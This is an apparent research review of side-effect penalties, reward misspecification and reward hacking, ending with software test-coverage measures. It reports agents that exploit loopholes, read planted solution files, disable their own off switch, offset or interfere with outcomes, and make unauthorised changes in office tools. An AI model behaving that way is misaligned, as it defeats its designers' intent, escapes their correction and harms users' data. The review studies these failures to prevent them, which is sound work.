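A designer who adds constraints one at a time will miss any variable she doesn't think of. Research on side effects instead starts from the default that the agent should leave everything unchanged except what the task requires.

### Holding everything else still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this default prevents any loss in their shared-budget model, provided the robot can follow it. Let s_J be the attributes the proxy mentions, s_K the ones it omits, and s_K⁰ the omitted attributes' starting values. The designer uses the proxy Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁰), which is the person's true utility U with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values. If the robot keeps those attributes fixed, Ũ equals U in every state it visits, so any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

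This keeps utility from falling but doesn't guarantee that it will rise. In the recommender example, a system that must keep diversity and well-being at 7 has no budget left to raise revenue or engagement above 1, so utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell overcome this by combining the default with regular changes to the proxy. At each step, the designer includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity in the proxy, and the robot holds the rest fixed. They prove that this process converges to the best feasible state if utility is concave and the budget constraint is convex. In the recommender example, the system could first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, raising utility to 18, and then trade well-being for engagement until both are 5, raising it to 20.

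Neth's objection about measuring every attribute also applies to this method, because attributes are hard to hold fixed if nobody has listed them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that the robot would have to avoid affecting a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

### A list of billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose a list of variables so long and varied that a powerful AI could not do anything drastic without disturbing at least one. Their suggestions include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect to need millions of variables, if not billions. People need not care about any of these variables, which serve only to reveal large changes.

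The AI's utility is U = u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To make that a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal arrives, ¬X that it doesn't, and V_w the values of all the listed variables in world w. One version of the penalty is

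R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

Comparing probabilities excludes accidents that nobody could have foreseen. In one of their examples, an AI gives an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this happens to swing a very close election. The choice had a large effect but hardly changed the predicted chance of either result, so it adds little to R.

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the number of distinguishable worlds grows exponentially with the number of variables, so they expect each variable added to the list to make it harder for the AI to find a harmful plan that escapes the penalty. This resembles the claim about free variables in reverse, because adding constraints leaves fewer loopholes.

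The formula above doesn't always work that way. Suppose the list has 30 yes/no variables, and without the AI each is an independent coin toss. Every combination has a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI forces one variable to "yes", half the combinations become twice as likely and the rest become impossible, so no probability changes by more than about one in a billion. If it forces ten variables, R is still only about one in a million. Adding more unpredictable variables would make R smaller for the same interference.

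Adding up the changes across all combinations and halving the total avoids this. The result is 0.5 when the AI forces one variable and 0.999 when it forces ten, however long the list is. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example and say softer versions could work. But a long list can't provide protection if the penalty combines the variables badly.

They are more worried about choosing the weight μ. A designer could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. They warn that she might lower it a million times without seeing any action, and the next step might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting, because if people notice that the AI has done anything, the news could affect policy and later research. Even a modest useful act might then count as a large impact.

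One way around this is to exempt the effect the designer wants, such as the contents of a single message from the AI. The penalty would still discourage other kinds of influence, but it would not make the message safe.

### Penalising lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look for a penalty that doesn't require a list of variables. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β × d(s; s′), where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β weights the penalty.

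Their measure, relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over every state x and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In the undiscounted version, it is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from s to x. In the discounted version, it is also lower for states that take longer to reach. The penalty is the average reachability that the agent has lost compared with the baseline.

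Suppose a robot can move freely around a room with ten vases and can break a vase but not repair one. At the start it can reach every combination of whole and broken vases. Once it breaks one vase, it can never return to the half of the states in which that vase is whole, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. If the room also contained a hundred radios that the robot could switch on and off, the penalty for breaking a vase would still be 0.5.

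The undiscounted penalty therefore depends on which changes the robot can't undo, not on how many variables the reward leaves free. The robot receives no penalty for leaving a burner lit if it could still turn it off, even though the household would object.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a related measure, attainable utility, in 2019. Krakovna and colleagues write it as

d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) × Σ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|,

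where the sum runs over a set 𝓡 of arbitrary reward functions, and V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if r were its reward function. Breaking a vase changes this value for any r that rewards keeping the vase whole. The designer doesn't have to list variables, but her choice of reward functions has a similar effect. If none of them depends on the vase, breaking it costs nothing.

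Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to replace unreachability, a simpler measure that depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Unreachability gives any irreversible action the maximum penalty of 1, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking more vases, but each additional vase adds less than the last. If we compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, the first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and the total for ten vases is 0.999.

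Suppose β is 1 and each vase the robot breaks saves it time worth 0.2 points. Breaking one vase isn't worthwhile, nor is breaking four, which saves 0.8 but incurs a penalty of 0.94. But breaking five saves 1.0 with a penalty of 0.97, and breaking all ten saves 2.0. The robot would spare the vases if only a few were in its way and break them all if there were many. Here the damage rises with the number of breakable objects, but only because of the shape of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might correct this.

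### What the agent should be compared with

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

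They tested these in gridworlds, small boards that an agent crosses one square at a time. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In Vase, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks.

The Box environment comes from the earlier *AI Safety Gridworlds* collection. A box blocks the agent's path to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses one point per move. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it.

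Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes in each world and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent did what the designer wanted, and 0 means it behaved unsafely. The table shows the scores without a penalty and with the discounted relative reachability penalty for each baseline.

| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
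|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Vase | 0.98 | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Box | 0 | safe | safe | safe |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent in Sushi took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. Eating it would have made some states permanently unreachable and increased the agent's penalty. With the inaction baseline, the agent in Vase rescued the vase, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so breaking it brought the world closer to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call the first behaviour interference and the second offsetting.

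Without a penalty, the agents mostly behaved well in Sushi and Vase, because disturbing the dish or putting the vase back earned them nothing. Adding the penalty made their score depend on what happened to the dish or the vase. In Box, the task reward alone favoured trapping the box, because that route was shorter. These tests show that changing the incentive can turn safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour while the objects stay the same. They can't show whether side effects increase with the number of objects, because each world has only one object at stake.

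The stepwise baseline did best here, but it can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase breaks only later, when the breakage is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen after each action if the agent then did nothing. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. If the agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

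In another test in the same paper, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses. They left it alone when the measure counted gains as well. But counting gains also increases the penalty for making improvements that people want.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. The results therefore show that a good weight existed, but a designer without those scores might not have found it. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which they say is not feasible beyond gridworlds. The ten-variable kitchen has about a million ordered pairs, and a kitchen with forty yes/no variables would have about 10^24.

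### Asking before changing anything

Zhang and colleagues have their robot ask the user for permission instead of calculating a penalty. The robot sorts the features of its world into free (it may change them), locked (it must not change them) and unknown (it is unsure). "Free" here means that the user permits a change to the feature, not that the reward ignores it. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise.

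In Zhang and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the robot already knows one safe but possibly slow route and may ask the user only one question, about at most k features. It chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question. The researchers tested this on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets that the robot might dirty. Their algorithm matched an exhaustive search with less computation. Because the researchers set the size of the question, the results don't show how the number of questions grows.

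*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) is a follow-up in which the robot starts without a known safe route. It asks about one feature at a time until it finds a route it may use or proves that there isn't one.

The order of the questions affects how many the robot has to ask. In one example, two routes share a feature that the user permits with probability 0.5, and each route also has its own feature that the user permits with probability 0.6. If the robot asks about the shared feature first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. If it starts with the feature that the user is most likely to permit, it needs 2.24.

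The main experiment used grids with 10, 12 or 14 carpets, with 200 random layouts for each number. The average number of questions the robot needed rose with the number of carpets but stayed between roughly 1.5 and 3. The robot never needed to ask about most of the unknown features.

The number of questions the robot asks can grow slowly with the number of carpets. Suppose the only route crosses n carpets, and the user permits each one independently with probability p. The robot asks about one carpet at a time until the user refuses or no carpets remain, so it asks (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) questions on average.

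| Chance that the user permits a carpet | 10 carpets | 40 carpets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 questions | 2.0 questions |
| 90% | 6.5 questions | 9.9 questions |

Adding thirty carpets barely changes the number of questions when the user is strict, but when the user is lenient, the number of questions rises by about half as the number of carpets quadruples.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the count, because it varied the number of unknown features while keeping the grid size and task type the same. But it measured the user's effort rather than damage. The robot never changes a feature without permission, so there are no harmful side effects by design.

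The extra features increased computing time. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds to find the best question, while Zhang and colleagues' approximate methods took a few seconds or less. Each relevant feature can be permitted, forbidden or unknown, so the exact method may have to consider up to 3^14, or about 4.8 million, states of knowledge.

The approach also depends on a list of features, and a feature missing from the list gets no protection. Krakovna and colleagues object that the approach is therefore not general. A strict default can prevent the robot from working at all. In Zhang and colleagues' switch example, the robot has no permitted route if the user protects both the carpet and door d2.

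### Language models with office tools

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar default to language-model agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. Each of its 201 simulated tasks lists the changes the user has authorised. Apart from minor bookkeeping, any other change the agent makes, including sending an email, counts as collateral damage. The test's designers therefore don't have to list everything that could go wrong.

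Eleven models attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in total. They achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs but made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. Among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

Many of these failures involved ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The models were told to ask for clarification in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. When the request was clear, they made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs.

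The study also found that unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the target belonged to a linked series or thread, or when related records were spread across several tools. The paper suggests that such links offer more opportunities for overreach, but describes the result as an association, not a causal effect.

Separating ambiguous from clear requests changes the picture considerably. The last column below follows from the paper's published rates and task counts.

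| Position of the target | All runs | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Outside recipients within reach | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| In a linked series or thread | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Related records in other tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

When the request was clear, links between records did not increase the rate of unauthorised changes. The doubling comes entirely from ambiguous requests, and the highest figure, 76.1%, is based on only eight tasks. These results give little support to the idea that a more connected environment is riskier in general. The benchmark also doesn't vary the number of changeable records separately, so it can't directly test whether that number matters.

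On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each achieved the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. These changes did not raise the models' test scores, so many of them look more like mistakes or misplaced helpfulness than reward exploitation.

The rates depend on how strictly the test defines permission. If an agent replies to a customer and also comments on a linked internal ticket, the comment counts as damage, although some users might welcome it. If only changes visible outside the organisation count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three human reviewers checked a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority in 78 cases, and that majority agreed with the benchmark in 72 of them.

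Stricter rules reduced the damage but made the agents less useful. In a separate test on 115 tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. Having the model write a structured preview of each change lowered that share by less, but the reduction in unauthorised changes was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

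## Studies of exploitation in harder and richer environments

None of the side-effect experiments increased the number of variables a reward leaves unconstrained and then measured the damage. A direct test of the count would do this while keeping the task, reward and agent the same. Most studies of reward exploitation have instead varied the agent's strength or the task's difficulty.

### Stronger agents in the same environments

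In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran one of the first systematic experiments, using four simulated environments. In one, the agent drives some of the cars on a busy road. In another, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak. In the third, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river. In the fourth, it chooses insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes.

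Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments and trained agents whose neural networks differed in size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment. In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored worse on the true objective. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt, which they call a phase transition.

One abrupt shift involved a self-driving car joining a motorway. The designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the motorway could keep moving, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress.

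When counting free variables, it helps to distinguish which of the nine flawed rewards left something out and which gave something the wrong weight.

| Flaw in the proxy reward | Number of rewards | True reward fell with network size |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight on a relevant quantity | 4 | 1 |
| Another quantity substituted | 2 | 1 |
| Relevant quantity left out | 3 | 3 |

The three omissions were the political damage from COVID restrictions, the price of diabetes treatment, and traffic away from the point where cars merge. In the COVID simulation, ignoring politics lowered the true reward, but giving too little weight to health did not.

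This is weak support for the claim about free variables. Pan and colleagues chose the nine rewards themselves, and they never increased the number of omitted variables step by step within one environment. The omitted variables were also coupled to the proxy. In the diabetes simulation, for example, the proxy rewarded lower health risk but left out the price of insulin. The larger network achieved a lower risk and gave more insulin. At the prices they used, an emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, yet the larger network's extra doses still cost more than they saved.

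Pan and colleagues also tried other ways of making an agent more capable. In Riverraid, a misweighted proxy had seemed harmless when only network size changed, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, testing the population more often gave the agent better information, but the true reward was slightly lower. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent choose its acceleration in finer steps lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Finer control gives the agent more freedom by adding actions, but it doesn't add variables that the reward ignores.

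Stronger agents sometimes exploit a reward less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that work with images and text, finds that a larger model exploits less when trained on a reliably checked reward, but that size could not make up for a poor reward.

### Harder games with the same loopholes

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varies the task instead of the agent. The researchers planted loopholes in text-based games so that a program could record every exploit automatically. Each game gave a language model access to files, including one with the solution and one with the game's source code, which contained a deliberate bug. In one experiment, five models played three games at five levels of difficulty, ten times per combination, for 750 runs in total.

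| Game | Easiest level | Hardest level | Planted bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | 6 guesses | 2 guesses | The game fills out short guesses with letters from the secret word |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3 disks | 7 disks | A larger disk can go on a smaller one |
| 15-Puzzle | 5 shuffling moves | 50 shuffling moves | Any two neighbouring tiles can swap |

For most models and games, the share of runs with an exploit rose with each level. This repeated pattern is more convincing than the individual rates, because each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs. Three exploits in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

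But the experiment doesn't test the count, because the solution file and the bug were present at every difficulty level. Allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or shuffling the 15-Puzzle for longer adds no variables. Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi adds one, the peg it sits on, but a player wins only by moving every disk to the right peg. The reward also constrains this variable, so n − k stays the same.

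In Tower of Hanoi, the same bug saves more moves as disks are added. With n disks, the shortest legal solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, while the shortest solution using the bug takes 2n − 1. The bug saves 2 moves at the easiest level, which has three disks (5 moves instead of 7), and 114 at the hardest, which has seven (13 instead of 127). Extra furniture in a kitchen could likewise make shortcuts more valuable.

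A second experiment in the same study made the loophole harder to find over six levels. The models played Wordle 30 times at each level, with only the solution file available. At the lowest level, the prompt told them where the file was. At higher levels, the researchers hid it deeper among more decoy folders and files, and at the highest level they encrypted it. The exploit rate fell steadily across the levels. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 exploited the file in every run at the lowest level and in none at the others.

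The decoys are free variables because their contents don't affect the score, so exploitation fell here as the number of free variables rose. The file's depth and the encryption also changed, so the study doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the decoys. Still, the result raises the possibility that a richer environment can hide a loophole as well as add new ones, which the claim about free variables doesn't account for.

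Other experiments with known loopholes have a similar limit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to make its environment more secure cut exploitation by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% of the original rate, without lowering success on the tasks. The tasks stayed the same, but the changes closed off particular exploits and did not vary the number of free variables. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on artificial machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and the researchers judged 57.1% of runs to be reward exploitation. That figure measures how readily agents take planted shortcuts, not how many shortcuts a richer environment would contain by accident.

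### Cases where the variable has a name

Dharna and colleagues collected anecdotes about accidental loopholes. They separate cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the reward may be reasonable but the environment lacks a constraint that its designers took for granted. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment together define the task. In several cases, we can name the exploited variable and ask whether a count of unconstrained variables would have included it.

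In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for reducing their enemies' hit points or shield points. Some units' shields regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and attacked again instead of finishing the units off. Because the reward depended on the variable they exploited, the number of shield points, a count of free variables would have left it out.

The count works better for a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The first version of the game had no outer boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. Their distance from the play area was a free variable, coupled to the reward because running kept them out of sight. The researchers fixed this by adding boundary walls and a penalty for leaving.

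A controller for a fusion reactor kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put the machine under heavy mechanical strain. The reward did not include strain. The team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it successfully. Strain was still absent from the reward, so n − k had not changed, but the controller could no longer cause strain by using those coils.

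The case closest to an experiment involves a simulated humanoid robot, in a simulation that normally stops when the robot's torso drops too low. When researchers removed that limit while searching for varied ways of walking, the robot fell over and slid along on its hips with its feet barely touching the ground. Freeing one variable had produced a new behaviour, but it was closer to a success than to an exploit, because the search rewarded novelty and the researchers wanted to see what would turn up.

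Dharna and colleagues conclude that optimisation can potentially exploit "every available degree of freedom". Their examples show that it exploits some, but not what share of free variables an agent typically exploits, because nobody listed the ones it left alone.

A collection also cannot include loopholes that nobody has found. One agent in the dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle. It ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, and the environment counted this as success. Other algorithms had trained in the same environment without discovering the trick. This agent's discovery would have added one to a count of known loopholes, although the environment and the reward had not changed.

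### The nearest published tests

The closest result comes from an appendix to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which measures how far true reward fell after its peak as agents optimised a proxy, and compares this drop with features of the environment. The number of states had no significant effect (r = −0.0116, p = 0.261). The average drop was about 0.02 on the paper's scale, and the confidence interval implies that a thousand more states would change it by between −0.008 and +0.002. The number of available actions did affect the drop, which surprised the researchers.

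This is evidence against the idea that size alone makes an environment easier to exploit. It does not test the effect of free variables, because an environment can gain states without gaining free variables. If each new state has its own reward value, the larger environment may have no free variables.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran a broader study, with 15 environments, 5 learning algorithms and 15,247 training episodes. They varied how often the agent received reward and how well the reward matched the true objective, and both affected how often exploitation occurred. The environments included Atari games and simulated robots, which differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of free variables. *SimHack* (2026) predicts when exploitation will become detectable in a planned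 training run. Its predictions hold across changes in model size, learning rate, the number of attempts and the order of prompts, which are all features of the training rather than the environment.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have added free variables to an otherwise fixed task and measured the change in exploitation.

### A rival count

An experiment could also test other counts. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose the share of quality dimensions that an evaluation leaves unchecked, (N − K)/N, where N is the number of dimensions the designer cares about and K is the number the evaluation covers. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's L − J divided by the total number of dimensions.

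They expect the share of unchecked quality dimensions to rise as an agent gains tools, because tools can interact. Their model assumes that an agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 quality dimensions, where α is the fraction of tool pairs that interact. If α is 0.5, the minimum is 10 dimensions for 5 tools and 115 for 20 tools. At that minimum, an evaluation that checks one dimension per tool would leave 50% of the dimensions unchecked with 5 tools and 83% with 20.

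Wang and Huang also claim that the agent's effort becomes more distorted as the unchecked share of dimensions approaches 100%. Their proof relies on an earlier proposition, which shows only that some distortion exists whenever any dimension is unchecked. Distortion doesn't have to grow with the unchecked share, even in their own model. Suppose every dimension matters equally, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the reward correctly weights the dimensions it covers. Suppose also that 90% of the agent's motivation comes from the reward and 10% from the true objective.

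| Share of dimensions unchecked | Loss of total quality |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 99% | 23% |
| 99.9% | 4% |

When the evaluation covers almost nothing, it gives the agent little reason to redirect its effort, so the agent spends most of it as the designer would. An agent with no commitment to the true objective would behave differently. So even under the theory, whether the share the evaluation covers predicts exploitation depends on the agent, and we would have to run an experiment to find out.

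### An experiment that would test the count

Suppose the task is the kitchen, and in every version the robot earns points for the same three jobs and loses points for taking time. None of the seven original free variables now offers a way to save time. The experimenter adds either radios, which nobody cares about, or gas valves, which the household wants shut.

Opening a valve that is coupled to the reward makes the hot water arrive sooner and saves half a second. An uncoupled valve is in the same place and turns the same way, but has no effect on the water. Five versions are enough to distinguish the rival counts. Exploitable variables are again those that are reachable, valued and coupled.

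| Kitchen | Free variables | Unchecked share | Exploitable variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 57% | 0 |
| 40 radios added | 47 | 57% | 0 |
| 40 valves added, none coupled | 47 | 94% | 0 |
| 40 valves added, 4 coupled | 47 | 94% | 4 |
| 4 valves added, all coupled | 11 | 73% | 4 |

If the number of free variables drives exploitation, the three kitchens with 47 free variables should be about equally bad. If the share of variables left unchecked drives it, the radios should make no difference. If only exploitable variables matter, the last two kitchens should do equally badly and the first three should show no exploitation. And if a crowded environment makes loopholes harder to find, as the decoy files in Wordle may have done, the robot should open fewer coupled valves when 36 useless ones surround them.

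The experimenter would score each run against everything the household cares about, using a measure that the robot never sees or trains on. With more valves, the robot is more likely to bump one open by accident. The experimenter can measure how often that happens in the kitchen with uncoupled valves, and any additional openings in the coupled version are exploitation. She could also calculate Baker's angle for each kitchen, since she wrote the household's preferences and knows the weights.

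Extra variables can interfere with learning even when they offer no loophole. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) added irrelevant readings to simulated robots' observations without changing the reward or the physics, and agents that received all the readings did worse as the number grew. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a safeguard detected steps that lead to exploitation less consistently when a small gridworld had ten supervisors instead of one, although the change was purely visual. The robot should therefore receive the same number of readings in every kitchen, with meaningless readings added in the smaller ones. The experimenter should also train a second robot directly on the household's full preferences. If that robot does the three jobs equally well in every kitchen, the larger kitchens are not simply harder.

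The kitchen with radios has a partial precedent. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a maze with an added vertical dimension that the agent could move through freely but did not need. After 300,000 steps, an algorithm that pursues a given goal had visited about 40% of the enlarged maze, and one that earns a bonus for novelty had visited about 65%. The study measured exploration, not exploitation, but an algorithm that explores more widely has more chances to find a coupled valve. The test would therefore need at least two algorithms, each with the same training budget in every kitchen.

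The experiment would also need agents of several sizes. Given the abrupt shifts Pan and colleagues found, a small network might leave every valve alone in all five kitchens, which would look like evidence that none of the counts matters. The experimenter would also have to train about 200 robots in each kitchen to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of runs with an exploit.

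A version for language models would take less compute because it requires no training. The planted files in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* already provide most of the setup. An experimenter could keep Wordle at six guesses, leave the solution file in one place, and vary only the number of other files and how many of them help a player win.

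## What software tests execute and what they check

Software engineers have long made a comparison like the one in the kitchen experiment. They measure how much of a program its tests leave unexamined, then count how many faults the tests miss.

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the result with assertions, which are conditions that must hold for the test to pass. A collection of tests, called a test suite, becomes a reward function when an agent writes the program and earns a point if every assertion holds. The state variables are everything the program can change, such as the value it returns, the records it updates and the files it writes. The reward constrains one of these variables only if some assertion depends on it.

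The usual measure of a test suite is code coverage. Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that the suite executes. Branch coverage is the share of the program's branches, the possible outcomes of each decision, that the suite executes. If an `if` statement has no `else`, a test in which the condition is true can execute every line but only one of the two branches. Neither measure accounts for the test oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the result is correct.

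Mutation testing takes the oracle into account. A tool inserts small faults into the program one at a time, such as deleting a line or reversing a comparison. It runs the suite on each faulty version, called a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that make a test fail. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so they should not count toward the score.

### A withdrawal that nobody checks

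This function withdraws money from a bank account. The test below it tries one withdrawal that is too large and one that isn't.

```python
def withdraw(accounts, log, name, amount):
    if amount > accounts[name]:
        return "Insufficient funds"
    accounts[name] -= amount
    log.append((name, amount))
    return "Withdrawn"

def test_withdraw():
    accounts = {"Ann": 100, "Ben": 50}
    log = []
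    assert withdraw(accounts, log, "Ann", 500) == "Insufficient funds"
    assert withdraw(accounts, log, "Ann", 30) == "Withdrawn"
```

Together the two calls execute every line of the function and both branches, so line coverage and branch coverage are 100%. But the test checks only the returned messages, so it leaves Ann's final balance, Ben's balance and the transaction log unconstrained.

Suppose the designer adds three assertions to the end of the test, one at a time. The first requires Ann to have 70 left, the second requires the log to contain only her withdrawal of 30, and the third requires Ben to still have 50. The table shows which wrong programs pass at each stage.

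| Wrong program | Messages only | Ann's balance added | Log added | Ben's balance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes the balance | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Writes nothing to the log | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Charges Ben as well as Ann | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Always deducts 30 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Refuses to let anyone empty an account | passes | passes | passes | passes |
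| Accepts negative amounts | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Each assertion constrains one more variable and excludes one more wrong program. After the third assertion, all three variables are constrained, but half of the wrong programs still pass because they mishandle only withdrawals that the test doesn't include. If the test also has Ann withdraw her remaining 70 and checks that her balance is 0, the programs in the fourth and fifth rows fail too.

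The program in the last row is the one printed above. A withdrawal of −50 adds 50 to the account because the function never checks that the amount is positive. Coverage doesn't reveal the missing check because there is no line to count as unexecuted.

A test suite can therefore leave a program unconstrained by not trying every input or not checking every effect. Line coverage is a rough guide to untried inputs, because an unexecuted line means no test used an input that reaches it. But in the bank example, coverage reaches 100% after two inputs. Line coverage doesn't show which effects are unchecked, and it stays at 100% in every column of the table.

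### Counting what the assertions check

Koster and Kao proposed state coverage in 2007 to measure unchecked effects. As Molina, Aguirre and Gorla (2025) describe it in *State Field Coverage*, a tool finds the statements that set an output variable and calculates the fraction that influence an assertion. They add that the only evidence for this version is a small experiment with a prototype.

Vanoverberghe, de Halleux and colleagues (2012), in *State Coverage*, extended the idea to all updates of a program's state. Their tool monitors the program as it runs:

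1. When the program changes a stored value, the tool records the line that changed it.
2. When an assertion reads a stored value, the tool marks the line that last changed that value.
3. State coverage is the number of marked lines divided by the number of recorded lines.

A finer version counts each combination of a line and an object separately. If one line updates two accounts, checking one account doesn't count as checking the other.

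Vanoverberghe and colleagues measured state coverage in two open-source libraries that already had good tests. In DSA, a library of data structures, the tests executed 98% of the code, but state coverage on the finer count was 69%. The researchers added 33 assertions to raise it to 100%, and they found five bugs. Adding a missing check revealed one of them, in a search tree that ignored duplicate values but still included them in its count of stored items. They found the other four, all in linked lists, after reaching 100%, when they noticed that full coverage had not required them to check whether two lists could share an item. It also had not required a check that the search tree kept its values in order. In the second library, they added 22 assertions and found no bugs.

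Checked coverage is the share of eligible statements that a tool collects by tracing backwards from the values that assertions examine. The tool that Schuler and Zeller (2011) describe in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage* collects every statement that supplied data for such a value, and every decision that controlled whether those statements ran. It repeats this for each collected statement, using only the dependencies that occurred during the test.

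In one example, a test executed 83% of the statements in a parser, a program that breaks text into its parts. Its checked coverage was 0% because the test never examined the parser's output. Adding a single assertion that the output existed raised checked coverage to 65%. The parser could still have returned the wrong output every time with the test still passing, so a statement can count as checked even when the test hardly constrains its effect.

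The table below applies these measures to the bank test. State coverage uses the definition by Vanoverberghe and colleagues, and checked coverage treats all five statements in the function as eligible. The mutation score comes from five mutants. One deletes the balance line, one deletes the log line, one adds the money instead of subtracting it, one replaces `>` with `>=`, and one replaces `>` with `<=`.

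| Test | Line coverage | State coverage | Checked coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 100% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Ann's balance added | 100% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Log added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Ben's balance added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Withdrawal of the last 70 added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding assertions can raise state coverage and checked coverage until every update has a check. Both assertions and the new input can raise the mutation score, so it partly measures both kinds of freedom.

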